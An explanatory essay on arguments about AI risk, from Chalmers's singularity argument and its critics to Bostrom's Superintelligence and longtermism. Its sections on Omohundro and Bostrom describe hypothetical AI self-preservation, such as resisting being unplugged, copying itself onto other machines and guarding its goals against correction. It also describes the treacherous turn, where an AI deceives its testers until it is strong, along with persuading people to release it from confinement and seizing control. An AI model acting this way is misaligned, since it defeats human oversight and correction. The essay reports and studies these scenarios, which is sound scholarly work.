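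Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. First, the brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do the same much faster. Lucas and Dreyfus had denied that a computer program could match the mind, but Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional program. If the brain relies on some other physical process, engineers could build a machine that uses the same process. He set Searle's objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour.

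The extension premise requires an "extendible" method of making AI, one that people can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but we can't easily improve that method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make the simulation cleverer either, so someone convinced only by Chalmers's argument from brain simulation needs a further reason to expect AI+. Chalmers thought simulated brains might still help by working faster than we do, and that machine learning and artificial evolution would be extendible.

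Chalmers supported the amplification premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. The proof depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good had left open whether the improvements would stay the same size or shrink towards nothing, and the thesis rules out their shrinking towards nothing. It only has to hold for one kind of machine over enough generations.

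Whether growth is proportionate also depends on how one measures intelligence. Scores of 100, 200 and 400 double each time, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines score 2, 2.3 and 2.6, and the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers therefore limited the argument to measures that fit our ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also offered a version for people who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. If better programmers can create still better programmers, then programming ability could explode, along with any other abilities that correlate with it. He thought this more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

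Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious threat to the proportionality thesis, but he thought people or machines would more likely prevent an intelligence explosion by choosing not to continue. He discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. They agreed that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

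### Four years to infinity

Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from the "speed explosion" that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky had described, but he noted that the two work well together. If each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, the designs will take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ calendar years and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point both speed and intelligence would have passed every finite level. Chalmers accepted that this is physically impossible, but he thought machines might still far surpass humans before reaching the physical limits.

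The explosion depends mostly on the machines getting faster. After ten generations, they would be about 1,000 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. If they got no faster, they would need 49 generations, or 98 years, to become 100 times as intelligent, which is too long to count as "soon after". Chalmers relied on faster hardware to support that part of the amplification premise.

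Chalmers put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Chalmers's three decades end in 2040, so his prediction could still come true, but in late 2026 it looks too cautious. Machine learning, one of the routes he left open, has produced systems that can now write working programs and discuss almost any subject. His threshold for AI is only the intelligence of an average human. Whether existing systems have reached it depends largely on how much weight one gives to the things they still do badly.

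### Could we make it go well?

Chalmers expected disaster if a powerful machine had the wrong values, even if those values were not hostile. For example, he did not expect humans to survive in the long run if the machine cared about scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence.

Chalmers preferred machines based on human brains, because they would probably share our basic values. With other machines, a programmer might write goals in directly, but someone who trains a machine can only influence its values by rewarding some actions and not others. Even good values might be lost if, for instance, an emergency forced a machine to build a powerful successor without time to get its values right. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that a machine and all its descendants would stay friendly. Chalmers considered this an ideal, but thought people were likely to reach advanced AI some other way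 first. He also suggested making early machines strongly averse to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next.

Precautions against intelligent machines might be unnecessary if intelligence brings morality with it. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if greater intelligence makes a machine more rational, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". David Hume thought that reason does not settle what we should want, so a machine of any intelligence could have any values. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. Kant's view isn't entirely reassuring for people who want to control machines, because a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject as irrational the values we gave it.

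Chalmers also considered confining machines to a simulated world inside a computer, where we could watch them before deciding whether to let them out. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" and argued that it was impossible, or at least pointless. We have to observe the machines to learn anything from them, and once we do, they can affect us. A superintelligence that knew enough about human psychology could work out what would make us release it. Keeping information about ourselves out of its world would help, but it could still find clues in that world's design.

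Chalmers nevertheless thought confinement was worth using for early and less capable systems. He wrote that we could slow down a simulation that worried us, but that if its inhabitants were conscious, switching it off would be "a form of genocide". He hoped that in the long run we would join the machines by enhancing our brains or moving our minds to computers. He spent much of the rest of the paper on whether an uploaded person would be conscious and still be the same person.

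### The symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses, and 26 appeared in 2012. The contributors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four who thought an explosion likely, about eleven who were sympathetic, three who were mildly sceptical and about seven who rejected the idea. He had set out his premises so that critics would have to choose which one to deny, but only three of the seven firm sceptics discussed his arguments in detail.

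One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, wrote *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012). In Chalmers's summary, McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit, and that nobody can extend a method forever. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each new machine as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, and that it needs an extendible method only for the short step from AI to AI+. This answer shows that his logic is valid, but not that machines will keep finding improvements of that size. McDermott's objection is still a good reason to doubt the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers partly conceded when he said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

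The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++, Chalmers's term for superintelligence. His reason was that no ordinary computer can create a machine that solves problems beyond the reach of every ordinary computer. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein might all fall within the limits of ordinary computation and still differ enormously in intelligence, so a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein without exceeding those limits. This reply is convincing, because Bringsjord's argument works only if superintelligence requires a different kind of computation, and Chalmers's definition doesn't require one.

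Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, attacked the equivalence premise, suggesting that the brain might be too complex to simulate in the time available and evolution too complex to repeat. Chalmers allowed roughly a century for simulating brain cells and their connections, another for any remaining structure and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". Allowing this much time makes his conclusion easier to defend but less urgent.

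A more sympathetic paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom had a greater effect on Chalmers. They pointed out that even if evolution produced intelligence on only a tiny fraction of planets, we would still find ourselves on one of them, so our existence doesn't show that the process is easy to repeat. Chalmers thought this point and the worry about complexity raised enough doubt that his argument should rely mainly on simulating the brain.

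Chalmers also disagreed with two contributors about how to stay safe. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine that would prevent anyone from building more advanced ones until we understood the risks. Chalmers feared that an ordinary AI would be easier to build and so would overtake the nanny. Hanson compared machines to a younger generation that could make contracts with its elders and obey the law. Chalmers replied that humans might have nothing to offer such powerful machines, and that the machines might have little reason to respect our laws.

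Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis. The best challenge he reported came from a teacher at one of his talks in Berkeley. The teacher imagined a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, including training teachers. By Good's reasoning, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one, because being 10 per cent better at teaching does not enable someone to produce pupils who are 10 per cent better still. Chalmers thought a defender of the intelligence explosion could argue that designing machines is different, but would need to explain why.

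### Thorstad's objections

The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar complaint. According to *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he accused believers in the singularity of confusing the ability to do a task with the ability to improve at it, and quoted Chalmers's claim that we could soon improve the learning algorithm behind an AI. The quotation is a poor example, because Chalmers was writing about people improving a machine, not a machine improving itself. The complaint applies better to the proportionality thesis.

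In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, gave the thesis the attention that Chalmers had wanted. He granted for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow very quickly for long enough to leave us far behind. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026, but its growth slowed instead.

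Thorstad gave five reasons for doubt. The first was that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and the second was that good ideas become harder to find. For example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s.

His third reason is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers eliminated nine-tenths of a program's running time but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. His fourth is that chips run into physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms. His fifth is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would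 say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad also found that Chalmers had offered very little evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had noted that Turing's ability to design things was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replied that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He added that it is weak evidence about intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. These are strong objections to Chalmers's example, but they do not show that the thesis is false.

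Thorstad also criticized the growth equation in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thought doubts about growth weakened the case for existential risk from AI. If machines improve slowly, rivals and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one machine could take control of the world. The danger may also be too distant for today's safety research to be useful.

### Answers to Thorstad

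Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, responded to Thorstad and other recent critics. They argued that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one, and nearly as worrying. For instance, a burst of progress that levelled off after a few years could still leave people too little time to make the new systems safe. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but rapid, dangerous self-improvement as credible.

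Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defended the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate. Thorstad's own figures suggest how growth could accelerate. He reports that the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those years, so each doubling took roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. If the researchers were programs whose output doubled whenever chip capacity did, they would more than keep up with the growing difficulty. So besides the claim that ideas get harder to find, Thorstad needs either bottlenecks or his claim that doubling computing power does much less than double what machines can achieve.

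A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this last point against Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, who had assumed that twice the computing power means twice as many AI researchers. The commenter objected that copies of one system all have the same ideas, so five copies would not produce results five times as good. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. Her copies could work on different problems and retrain, while a company that kept hiring would eventually have to settle for worse engineers. The commenter agreed that a few Avas would be useful, but thought a company staffed entirely by them would share all her blind spots.

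By 2026, AI developers were using their own systems to write code, and the argument about machines that help to build their successors was no longer purely hypothetical. But the share of the work that machines do is a poor measure of an intelligence explosion. Suppose that AI systems instantly finish half of the work on a new model, while people do the other half at their usual pace. The company then produces new models twice as fast, but it cannot go any faster until machines take over more of the work. To support Chalmers's argument, each generation would have to make the next one arrive sooner or improve by at least as much.

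## The argument of Superintelligence, 2012 to 2014

Chalmers was mainly interested in whether machine intelligence would explode. Bostrom was more interested in what the machines would do afterwards. He gave his account of their goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper in *Minds and Machines*, and two years later he built his book *Superintelligence* around it. The book has many digressions, but its main argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

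1. People can build superintelligent machines.
2. Once a machine reaches roughly human ability, it may become superintelligent quickly.
3. If it does, the first project to get there may be able to take control of the world.
4. The machine's final goals need not resemble ours, and it is hard to give it ours.
5. Most final goals would give the machine reason to resist correction and to gather resources that people depend on.
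6. So the first superintelligence may take permanent control and use the world for something people do not value, which would be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom called catastrophe a "plausible default outcome", meaning roughly what we should fear if nobody takes successful precautions, which is a weaker claim than a prediction. Someone who changed every "may" in the argument to "will", and gave each premise a 70 per cent chance assuming the ones before it, would put the conclusion at only about 17 per cent. The total risk from AI would be higher, because a disaster could also happen in other ways, such as a war between several machines.

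### More than one route

Bostrom described several routes to superintelligence, including ordinary programming, simulated brains and the biological enhancement of people, so an objection to one route does not refute the first premise. He also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A machine could think like a person but much faster, it could combine many lesser minds, or it could think better than any person could, however fast that person thought.

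Counting speed as a form of superintelligence strengthens the case for simulated brains. A copy of an ordinary brain that ran 10,000 times as fast would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Vinge had doubted that speed was enough, since a dog's mind would not reach human insights however fast it ran. That is a fair objection to treating speed and quality as equivalent, but human engineers, unlike dogs, already know how to improve computers, and a fast team of them might design a better mind.

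### The takeoff equation

Bostrom called the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence the takeoff. A slow one would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expressed its speed in an equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. People supply most of the effort at first, until a point that Bostrom called the crossover, after which the system supplies most of it.

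Suppose a machine starts at level 1, recalcitrance stays at 1, and engineers supply one unit of effort a year. The machine gains one level a year and reaches level 6 after five years. Now suppose the machine does the work instead, and its effort equals its own level. It improves at a rate of one level a year when it is at level 1, and ten levels a year when it is at level 10. Its level grows exponentially, doubling about every eight months. The machine is at level 148 after five years and past level 22,000 after ten.

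The result is very different if recalcitrance rises with capability. If recalcitrance always equals the machine's level, the machine still gains only one level a year. At level 10, for example, it supplies ten times as much effort as it did at the start, but each step also takes ten times as much effort. After five years it is at level 6, just as if the engineers had done the work. If recalcitrance rises with the square of the level, the machine slows down and reaches only about level 3.3 after five years.

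The speed of a takeoff therefore depends on recalcitrance, which people can measure only by seeing how much effort an improvement took. This makes the equation close to a definition. It helps people say what they disagree about, but it gives them no reason to expect a fast takeoff. Bostrom gave separate reasons to expect one. For example, if software was the last missing piece, there might already be enough computers to run the new program very fast or in many copies. A machine that had just learned to read well could also learn the contents of whole libraries. Thorstad's evidence that good ideas become harder to find suggests instead that recalcitrance rises.

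Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's own institute, questioned the sudden takeoff in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018), a talk to effective altruists in London. He said the standard disaster story starts with one system quickly becoming far more capable than every other system and every person, and he thought it was unclear whether we should expect such a jump. He also complained that most of the published case was in *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, that most of it predated the rise of deep learning, and that few sceptics had examined it point by point. Garfinkel did not consider his doubts decisive and still thought AI safety was one of the more promising fields to work in.

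Since he spoke, leading companies have usually released comparable systems within months of one another, which fits his view better than one company leaping ahead would. But Bostrom's claim is mostly about what happens after the crossover, so steady progress before it is weak evidence against him. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's point about a burst of progress lasting only a few years supports the claim that AI may advance too fast for safety research to keep up. It gives weaker support to the claim that a single project would end up in charge, because a few years may be long enough for others to catch up.

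### How much is a lead worth?

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to dominate the world completely. Leading projects in strategically important technologies have often been months or a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff that lasted a few days would therefore probably end before the second project began its own. If takeoff lasted decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom also discussed worlds with many competing machines.

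By the equation, if one project is six months behind another and both grow exponentially at the rate in the example above, the leader is always about 1.65 times as capable, which may not be enough to conquer anybody. If recalcitrance is constant but ten times lower, the same six months make the leader 148 times as capable. If recalcitrance rises in step with capability, the leader is at level 11 after ten years and the follower at 10.5. Bostrom's argument therefore requires machines to improve themselves so quickly that a short lead becomes a huge one. It also requires that rivals can't close the gap by spying or hiring away staff.

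Even a huge lead might go unused. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom replied that moral scruples, divided authority and fear of failure hold human governments back. A machine with a single goal might have none of these, and might be more certain that its plan would work. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the machine's goals.

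### Almost any goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, whose minds seem to have been very different, are close together in this larger space of possible minds.

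Three important qualifications apply. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal must also guide the system's decisions, which may take some intelligence. And a machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself.

The phrase "in principle" also limits the thesis to a claim about which agents are possible. Bostrom noted that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. He thought a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

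Finally, by intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, not rationality in the fuller sense that some philosophers use. Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom could agree and still call him intelligent, because the man could be very good at planning for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

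For the same reason, Bostrom did not think the thesis depended on Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Even if some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already found a way to predict some of a machine's behaviour even if its goal could be almost anything. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described several "drives", tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

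In a conference talk transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't win games when it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. More computers would help it play, so it would break into other machines and copy itself. He compared it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It would also want to improve its own software, since a better algorithm would help in every later game.

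Programmers might try to prevent this by making the robot averse to changing its own code. Omohundro answered that the robot would look for a way around the aversion, perhaps by building another program to do what it could not do itself.

He also expected such machines to become increasingly consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip and ending up no better off. Rivals can exploit mistakes like this, so a machine that can inspect itself has reason to remove them in advance, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

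### What Bostrom changed

Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering and accepted the underlying idea, but he disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want from life, but nobody has a drive to do it. He used the term "instrumental values" instead, meaning things worth having because they help with something else. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some of these values, of which he named five, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

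One is self-preservation. A machine can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

Another instrumental goal is goal-content integrity, which means an agent keeping its final goals unchanged. Bostrom thought that for software this was in a sense more basic than survival. Deleting a program might not hinder its goal if a copy with the same goal carried on, but the goal would suffer if the program survived with a different one.

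Cognitive enhancement is useful because a better reasoner makes better decisions. Bostrom was more cautious on this point than Omohundro. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never meets one, or never bets, may have little reason to make them consistent. An agent with good advisers may also not need to be clever itself.

Technological perfection would let the machine do more with the same materials, and resource acquisition would give it more of them. Even a modest goal may not limit how much it takes. Suppose that a machine's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. It makes them, counts them and calculates a 99.9 per cent probability that there are 32. Another count would raise that probability slightly, and better instruments would raise it further. If checking carries no penalty and no other action would serve its goal better, the machine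 could go on acquiring resources indefinitely. An obvious remedy is to penalize it for using resources, but then somebody has to choose the right penalty.

Resistance to correction follows mainly from self-preservation and goal-content integrity, and both have exceptions. A machine might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it in a bargain. It might also drop a part of its goal that uses a lot of memory and will probably never matter. These exceptions do little to help people correct a superintelligence, because in both cases the machine changes its goal only when doing so serves the goal it already has.

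Bostrom also combined orthogonality and instrumental convergence, which had mostly been separate ideas. Together they suggest that a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi might take our resources to build more computers. Orthogonality alone allows such a machine to be harmless, and instrumental convergence would be less worrying if every intelligent machine also cared about people.

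The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test this in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asking what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He found a bias towards keeping their desires unchanged, as Bostrom had predicted, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. But he found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that his results at best weakly supported the expectation of catastrophe.

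The philosopher Christian Tarsney partly defended the claim in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He agreed that it often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. But he thought it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Bostrom had likewise said that competition between machines complicates the reasons for gathering resources. So the case for convergence is strongest for a machine that already has a decisive strategic advantage, and people who reject a sudden takeoff have reason to be less sure of convergence.

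### Would a clever machine reconsider?

Perhaps a machine clever enough to take over the world would also see that turning it into paperclips is a bad idea. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made this objection precise in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduced the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They thought both were true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

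Bostrom defines superintelligence as a general ability that exceeds ours in virtually all domains, and ethics is one of those domains. But when he separates intelligence from goals, he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill in reaching a given goal. If the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon also argued that choosing one meaning would not fix this problem. Existing Go programs have superhuman skill in reaching a given goal, but they are not a threat because they never think about anything except Go. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think about things outside the game, such as bribes, electricity and its own off switch. Müller and Cannon found it arbitrary to suppose that a program could do this but could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

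The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the whole argument needs only one meaning of intelligence, skill in reaching goals. He accepted that a superintelligence could think about its final goal. But he argued, as Bostrom had in 2003, that it would judge any new goal by the one it already had, so it would nearly always keep the old one.

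The paperclip machine could still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagined a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine agrees to preserve ecosystems instead. In return, the stronger machine offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as a Swedish mountain. The paperclip machine would accept and rewrite its goal because doing so would leave more paperclips than refusing.

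He also denied that it was arbitrary which thoughts the Go machine would accept. A cleverer mind is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The claim that "killing all humans has negative utility" may also be false, if it means that the machine would win fewer games. If it means that killing everyone would cause suffering, the machine can accept it and act no differently, because its only goal is to win at Go.

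This seems right as a reply to the charge of ambiguity, because someone can reason about ethics without being moved by it. A swindler, for example, may understand honesty better than his victims do and use that understanding to rob them.

But Häggström admitted that his reply assumes machines can have stable final goals, which is part of what he was defending. The reply would fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is bound to act on them. He doubted this combination, which he called the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but did not rule it out. Someone who gave it a 20 per cent chance should reduce their estimate of the danger by at most a fifth.

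The reduction might be smaller, because what is truly moral might not be good for us. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom considered whether pleasure might be the only thing of value. A machine that acted on this view might convert all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested a compromise in which humans and animals keep the Milky Way and the machine gets almost everything else.

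Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a possibility between these extremes, in which a machine's goals drift over time and settle at one of a limited number of points. Engineers would then have less freedom than under the orthogonality thesis, but they could still try to start the machine near a good point. Human goals do seem to drift, and *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018), an earlier paper, examined the messiness of human motivation as one of four problems. Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that the only general intelligences we know sometimes revise their goals.

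### Make us smile

If a machine won't correct its own goals, people have to give it good ones at the start. Bostrom called the problem of how to do this the value-loading problem. His example was a machine whose goal is to make people smile. The programmers expect it to tell jokes or cure diseases, and while it is weak it may do so. Once it is powerful, it can achieve its goal more reliably by paralysing everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin.

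The programmers could forbid the machine to interfere with faces, but it might then stimulate the part of the brain that controls facial expressions. They could replace smiling with happiness, which is closer to what they wanted, but the machine might then put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Each correction rules out one bad solution, and the machine then looks for the next best one, which the programmers may not have foreseen.

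In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence has the goal of making us smile. It would know what its programmers really meant, but that knowledge would not change its goal. He therefore preferred methods in which the machine has to find out what its goal is. Suppose some people write down a set of values and seal it in an envelope, and the machine's goal is to promote whatever is written there. It can't open the envelope, so it studies the people who wrote the note. As it learns more about them, it gets better at serving their values. This avoids writing out all of morality in code, but someone still has to specify whose values are in the envelope and what counts as evidence about them.

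Garfinkel thought examples like these were hard to connect with real machine learning. In the examples, a machine is already highly intelligent when someone gives it a goal. In practice, developers usually give a system feedback from the beginning, so its behaviour and abilities develop together. They also do not have to state exactly what they want. Nobody can write down precisely how to recognize a face or fly a helicopter, but engineers have trained machines to do both. He saw no clear reason why training machines to follow human preferences should be so much harder.

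In a 2020 interview on the podcast of the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, he added that the range of possible goals is weak evidence of danger. Most possible ways of putting together the parts of an aeroplane would produce something that can't fly, but this is little guide to how safe aeroplanes are, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible goals would be disastrous, most of the goals that developers actually produce might not be.

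This is a strong objection to anyone who treats orthogonality as evidence that disaster is likely. Bostrom was more careful in 2012, writing only that we cannot assume a superintelligence will share our values. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, he also needs the claim that value loading is difficult.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, defended that step in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argued that developers do not choose a modern system's goals, because training rewards useful behaviour and preserves whatever internal motives happen to produce it. They compared this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar provided energy, though people later invented sweeteners with almost none. This answers Garfinkel's point about random choice, because a process that isn't random can still produce a goal nobody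 wanted. The comparison shows how training could go wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that it will, because developers can inspect their results and try again when they see a problem, and nothing similar happened in evolution.

### The treacherous turn

Developers might test a machine by keeping it in a sealed environment, watching how it treats people, and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objected that a machine with bad goals may have as much reason to behave well there as one with good goals. People will shut it down or change it if it misbehaves while it is weak, but they may release it if it cooperates. It would therefore cooperate until it was strong enough to overcome human opposition, and then stop. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He had described the same change in the 2012 paper, where a machine that expects to calculate more digits of pi by destroying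 humanity "would instantly take a sinister turn".

Suppose that before the test people think a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe machines always pass. If unsafe machines are too simple to hide anything and fail 80 per cent of the time, a machine that passes has an 83 per cent chance of being safe. If unsafe machines are clever enough to pass every time, the chance stays at 50 per cent, so the test becomes uninformative as machines become more dangerous.

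Bostrom argued that a good safety record could mislead people. He imagined years in which smarter machines have fewer accidents, leading developers and governments to conclude that intelligence makes machines safer. That conclusion would hold for weak machines, whose failures come from incompetence, but not for a machine that was behaving well only until it became strong enough to act against people.

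His argument is weaker if machines improve gradually. Before any machine can deceive people perfectly, there should be some that try and do it badly, and developers could learn from catching them. But developers might also retrain each machine until the signs of deception disappear, which could leave them with either an honest machine or one that had learned to hide its deception better. To tell which they had, they would need a test that did not depend on the machine's behaviour.

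## Ord, MacAskill and longtermism, 2009 to 2025

Someone who accepted everything in *Superintelligence* would still have to decide how to divide money between preventing an AI disaster and other causes, such as preventing malaria. Toby Ord and William MacAskill came to this question through their work on charitable giving. In 2009 they and Ord's wife, the doctor Bernadette Young, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. At first it concentrated on poverty and disease in poor countries. Its founders argued that a distant person's life counts as much as a nearby person's, and that some charities do far more good per pound than others.

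Sidgwick had said the same about distance in time, and Ord knew that argument well, since Parfit had helped supervise his doctorate. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that he was slow to turn to the future because present suffering felt more real to him. He changed his mind when he concluded that the risks to humanity's future were just as urgent and even more neglected.

MacAskill took longer than Ord to accept longtermism. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he recalled that he glibly dismissed the idea when a colleague first put it to him, because real people had real problems now. The ethical argument kept bothering him, but he couldn't see what anyone could do about the distant future. He took the idea more seriously after learning about technologies that might soon threaten or shape that future. Both he and Ord gave these accounts in books meant to persuade others to make the same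 change.

Ord and MacAskill coined the word "longtermism" around 2017 for the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. That year the philosopher Hilary Greaves became the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists developed the argument in academic papers. The institute also published work by some of the argument's best critics before it closed in 2025.

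### The value of the far future

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defended the bolder view that our impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today. They defined the far future as everything more than about a century from now. They distinguished a claim about value from a claim about what we ought to do. The value claim is that in the most important decisions people now face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The decisions they had in mind were how to spend money that could go to any cause and which career to follow.

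Their argument for the value claim has three main steps:

1. The expected number of future lives is vast.
2. We can now do things that would predictably make the far future better.
3. The best of these do far more expected good per dollar than the best ways of helping people in the near future.

For the first premise, they gave three estimates of the number of future lives. Their "restricted" estimate is 10¹⁴, which assumes that ten billion people live in each century for a million years, about as long as other human-like species have lasted. Their "low" estimate is 10¹⁸, and their main one is 10²⁴, which allows for some chance that people will settle space or that conscious minds will run on computers. A 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way would by itself add 10³² expected lives, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the largest futures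 are.

One objection to the second premise is that the effects of our actions fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill replied that some effects last because the world can settle into a state it rarely leaves. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is rule by a superintelligence, which could stay in power by copying itself indefinitely and watching for any challenge.

For the third premise, they compared malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 (0.025 lives per $100), with three ways of helping the far future. The table gives their estimates of the benefit per $100, measured in lives.

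| Spending | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI is the only one of these three causes that beats bednets on every estimate, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, whereas Greaves and MacAskill admitted that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about the value of AI safety work. They assumed that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. If both figures were 0.001 per cent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the restricted estimate, fewer than bednets would. They thought it unreasonable to be that pessimistic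 about the spending and that optimistic about AI, but conceded that others might disagree.

The risk from AI also gives longtermists an answer to philosophers who do not count the absence of happy future people as a loss. If a superintelligence or a dictator took over, there might still be an enormous population, perhaps of conscious machines, and almost everyone agrees that it matters whether those lives go well. This answer doesn't apply if a machine kills everyone and leaves nothing conscious behind, which is morally much more like extinction by an asteroid.

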